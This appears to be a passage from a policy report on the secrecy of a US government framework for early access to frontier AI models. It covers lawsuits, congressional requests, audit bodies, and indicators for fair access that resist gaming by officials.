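Anyone can apply to OpenAI's programme, but it is harder to assess without knowing how many applicants there were or how large they were. The 2,000 organisations and workspaces that had Daybreak access by September could reflect either a generous programme or one that turned most small operators away.

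Classification explains little of this secrecy. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, is suing for the records, and its *Complaint* (2026) points out that the order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. A White House official reportedly agreed that the framework was unclassified, but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

The group asked four agencies on 7 August for the framework's text, the participants' names and the criteria for granting access, and sued on 1 September. It is not asking for the classified benchmark or threshold. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains that the group also asked the court for a preliminary injunction because new models keep arriving and old records soon lose their value. The framework was still secret six weeks later.

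Winning the case would provide names and rules, which would be enough to estimate incumbents' advantage. It would not provide most of the other indicators, because the Freedom of Information Act covers only records that already exist. If no official has recorded when each applicant entered and left the queue, a court cannot order the agency to calculate a median wait.

In September, more than 25 organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. Their letter sensibly accepted that officials might have good reasons to withhold some parts. Officials could make a similar concession by publishing the totals but not the names.

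### Totals without names

The government has published such totals before. The inspector general's 2014 report on Enhanced Cybersecurity Services gave the number of organisations using the service and their sectors without naming the organisations. Surveillance is more sensitive, yet the Office of the Director of National Intelligence publishes the number of court orders obtained under certain surveillance laws every year, with estimates of how many people the intelligence agencies targeted. Companies are allowed to report the number of national security orders they receive in bands, such as 0 to 499.

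An early access programme could publish a table with one row for each sector and size group, showing how many organisations were eligible, applied, won approval and used the model. If only two large water companies had access, many people could guess their names, so the publisher might merge any group with fewer than five members into a larger one. It would also have to check that readers could not work out the small group's numbers by subtracting the other rows from the total.

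A zero could also be dangerous, because attackers would learn from it that no water company had the model. Publishing the figures for each model 90 days after its general release would greatly reduce this risk, because by then any water company could have bought access. Late figures would not help a hospital that is missing out on the current model, as Protect Democracy's argument about speed implies, but they would still show whether hospitals missed out on the previous four models.

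Several bodies could compile the table. Inspectors general audit departments from the inside and can subpoena documents from private companies, including a developer's record of whom it nominated. But the order divides the work among the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, so several inspectors general would have to cooperate. The heads of the departments involved can block some audits on national security grounds, though they must tell Congress. President Trump also dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025, which may make their successors cautious.

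The Government Accountability Office works for Congress and can follow a programme across departments. It often writes a restricted report for lawmakers and a public version without the sensitive details. But it has less power over private companies, so it might see the government's list of partners but not a developer's list of organisations the developer chose not to nominate.

Congressional committees can demand information from officials and companies. The intelligence committees can also read classified material, but their members cannot freely publish what they read. Committees also have few staff to clean up thousands of application records.

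Cleared outside assessors could compile the access figures. The Federation of American Scientists proposed federally funded research centres as a check on the government's model evaluations, and the same centres could do this work too. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, describes 41 such centres sponsored by 12 agencies.

But the Defense Department must approve all work by its ten centres before it goes on contract. The NSA is part of that department, so the department would have a say over an audit of its own agency. An Energy Department centre would be a better choice, since that department sponsors 16 centres and has no named role in the order. The limits on working for other agencies should not rule out such a centre, because few private companies could offer both clearances and independence from AI developers.

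The centres also show why a warning pattern is not proof. Their sponsors can renew contracts every five years without competition, and Gallo mentions one laboratory that has worked under the same contract since 1964. The indicator for uncompeted awards would flag that contract. The innocent explanation is that long contracts help a centre keep expert staff and resist pressure, though some members of Congress question the practice.

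The Government Accountability Office is probably the best body to define the indicators and publish the results, with help from an inspector general who can obtain the developers' records. The Commerce Department's testing centre is a weaker candidate as long as the White House wants the centre's officials to report to it informally.

### Requests and bills in Congress

Executive Order 14409 does not require anyone to report who gets access, so Congress has had to ask. In a letter of 8 June, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called for a hearing with the Treasury and Commerce secretaries (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). In August the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to hold hearings on the June restrictions.

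The most detailed request is a U.S. Senate (2026) letter of 3 August, in which Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democrats put nine questions to six senior officials. The questions cover, among other things, the standards and legal authority for restricting a model, whether outside experts can take part in benchmarking, how affected companies can appeal, and how officials will avoid disrupting access for operators and allies. The senators asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

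That format would suit access figures well, with totals in the answer and names in the annex. But none of the nine questions covers how many organisations sought or received early access. The question about appeals comes closest to an indicator, but it covers the procedure, not how often anyone uses it. Even a complete reply would therefore not let outsiders calculate most of the nine indicators. A tenth question could ask how many operators of each size and sector applied, received access and ran a scan within 30 days.

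*Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators asked in October about industry influence on the framework. An answer could help reveal capture by showing who proposed which rule. No reply to either letter is publicly known.

The senators may soon have more leverage. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts more congressional oversight after the Democrats' gains in November, with inquiries starting early in the new Congress. A senator who moves from the minority to a committee chair can usually obtain a subpoena instead of just writing letters. The law firm advises AI companies to review their past dealings with the government and check how they keep documents. Following this advice would also help investigators, since old drafts and emails are the best evidence of who asked for what.

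Four bills deal with related problems:

| Bill | Main purpose | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Transparency, independent audits and security tests for frontier systems | Pending |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | The Commerce Department would tell congressional leaders about serious incidents | Pending |
| Frontier Act | An early attempt at rules for frontier models | Recently introduced |
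| AI Kill Switch Act | An early attempt at rules for frontier models | Recently introduced |

De Mooy describes the first two bills, and the Center for American Progress mentions the other two. All four are mainly about the models and their dangers, but a short amendment to any of them could add a duty to publish the number of applicants and partners by size and sector. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

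De Mooy proposes yearly unclassified statistics on the models reviewed, the length of each review and the outcome. If the reviewing authority failed to report, it would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures could end the programme unless lawmakers renewed it. Her statistics would be a good start, but they would cover models and not operators. Yearly publication is also slow when a head start lasts about six months. The provision for ending the programme would need to be written into law, because a president could drop it from a voluntary framework at any time.

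### Gaming, small numbers and cost

Officials judged by an indicator may improve the number instead of the programme. When English hospitals had to treat emergency patients within four hours of arrival, some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were free. An early access programme could approve 500 rural hospitals that cannot use the model, or return every difficult application as "incomplete" to restart the clock.

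Indicators that check one another are harder to manipulate. For example, approving hospitals that cannot use the model would raise the admission rate but lower the share of admitted hospitals with working access. The programme should measure delay from the first application, whatever happens to that application later. Someone outside the programme should define "eligible", because officials could otherwise improve the admission rate by declaring most small operators ineligible. A determined manager could still get round these safeguards, so auditors should occasionally telephone a few hospitals and ask whether they have used the model.

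A more serious objection is that, when numbers are small, chance alone can produce a gap that looks like favouritism. In the invented case with 60 qualified operators, suppose newcomers had received seven of the 40 places instead of ten. Their success rate would be 47%, compared with 73% for incumbents. If officials had drawn the 40 names by lottery, newcomers would still have received seven places or fewer about 6% of the time. An analyst who checked 20 fair programmes would therefore expect to find about one result like this.

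Repeating the calculation for several models would help, though the results would not be fully independent if the same officials and applicants took part each time. With so few cases, an auditor can also read all 20 refusals in a few days and check whether the reasons make sense. The percentages are then best used to decide which files to read first.

Measurement also takes time away from security work. If each of 200 partners spent two hours a quarter on a questionnaire, the total would be 1,600 hours a year, or nearly one full-time job. That is manageable for the programme as a whole, but a utility with one part-time technician might reasonably refuse to fill in another form.

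Most of the data could come from existing records. A table with one row per applicant, listing its size, sector, earlier contracts, eligibility, the date of each stage, the decision and the reason, would be enough to measure incumbents' advantage, waiting times and the share of refusals with reasons. A small utility would only have to state its size, sector and earlier contracts once, when it applies. The admission rate also requires a count of the eligible organisations that never applied, which analysts could estimate from public registers once they know the criteria. Adding the date of the first scan from the developer's logs would let analysts measure working access and, with outside tests of open models, the head start. Timed drills for replacing a supplier cost much more, so they make sense mainly for operators that cannot safely interrupt their services, such as hospitals.
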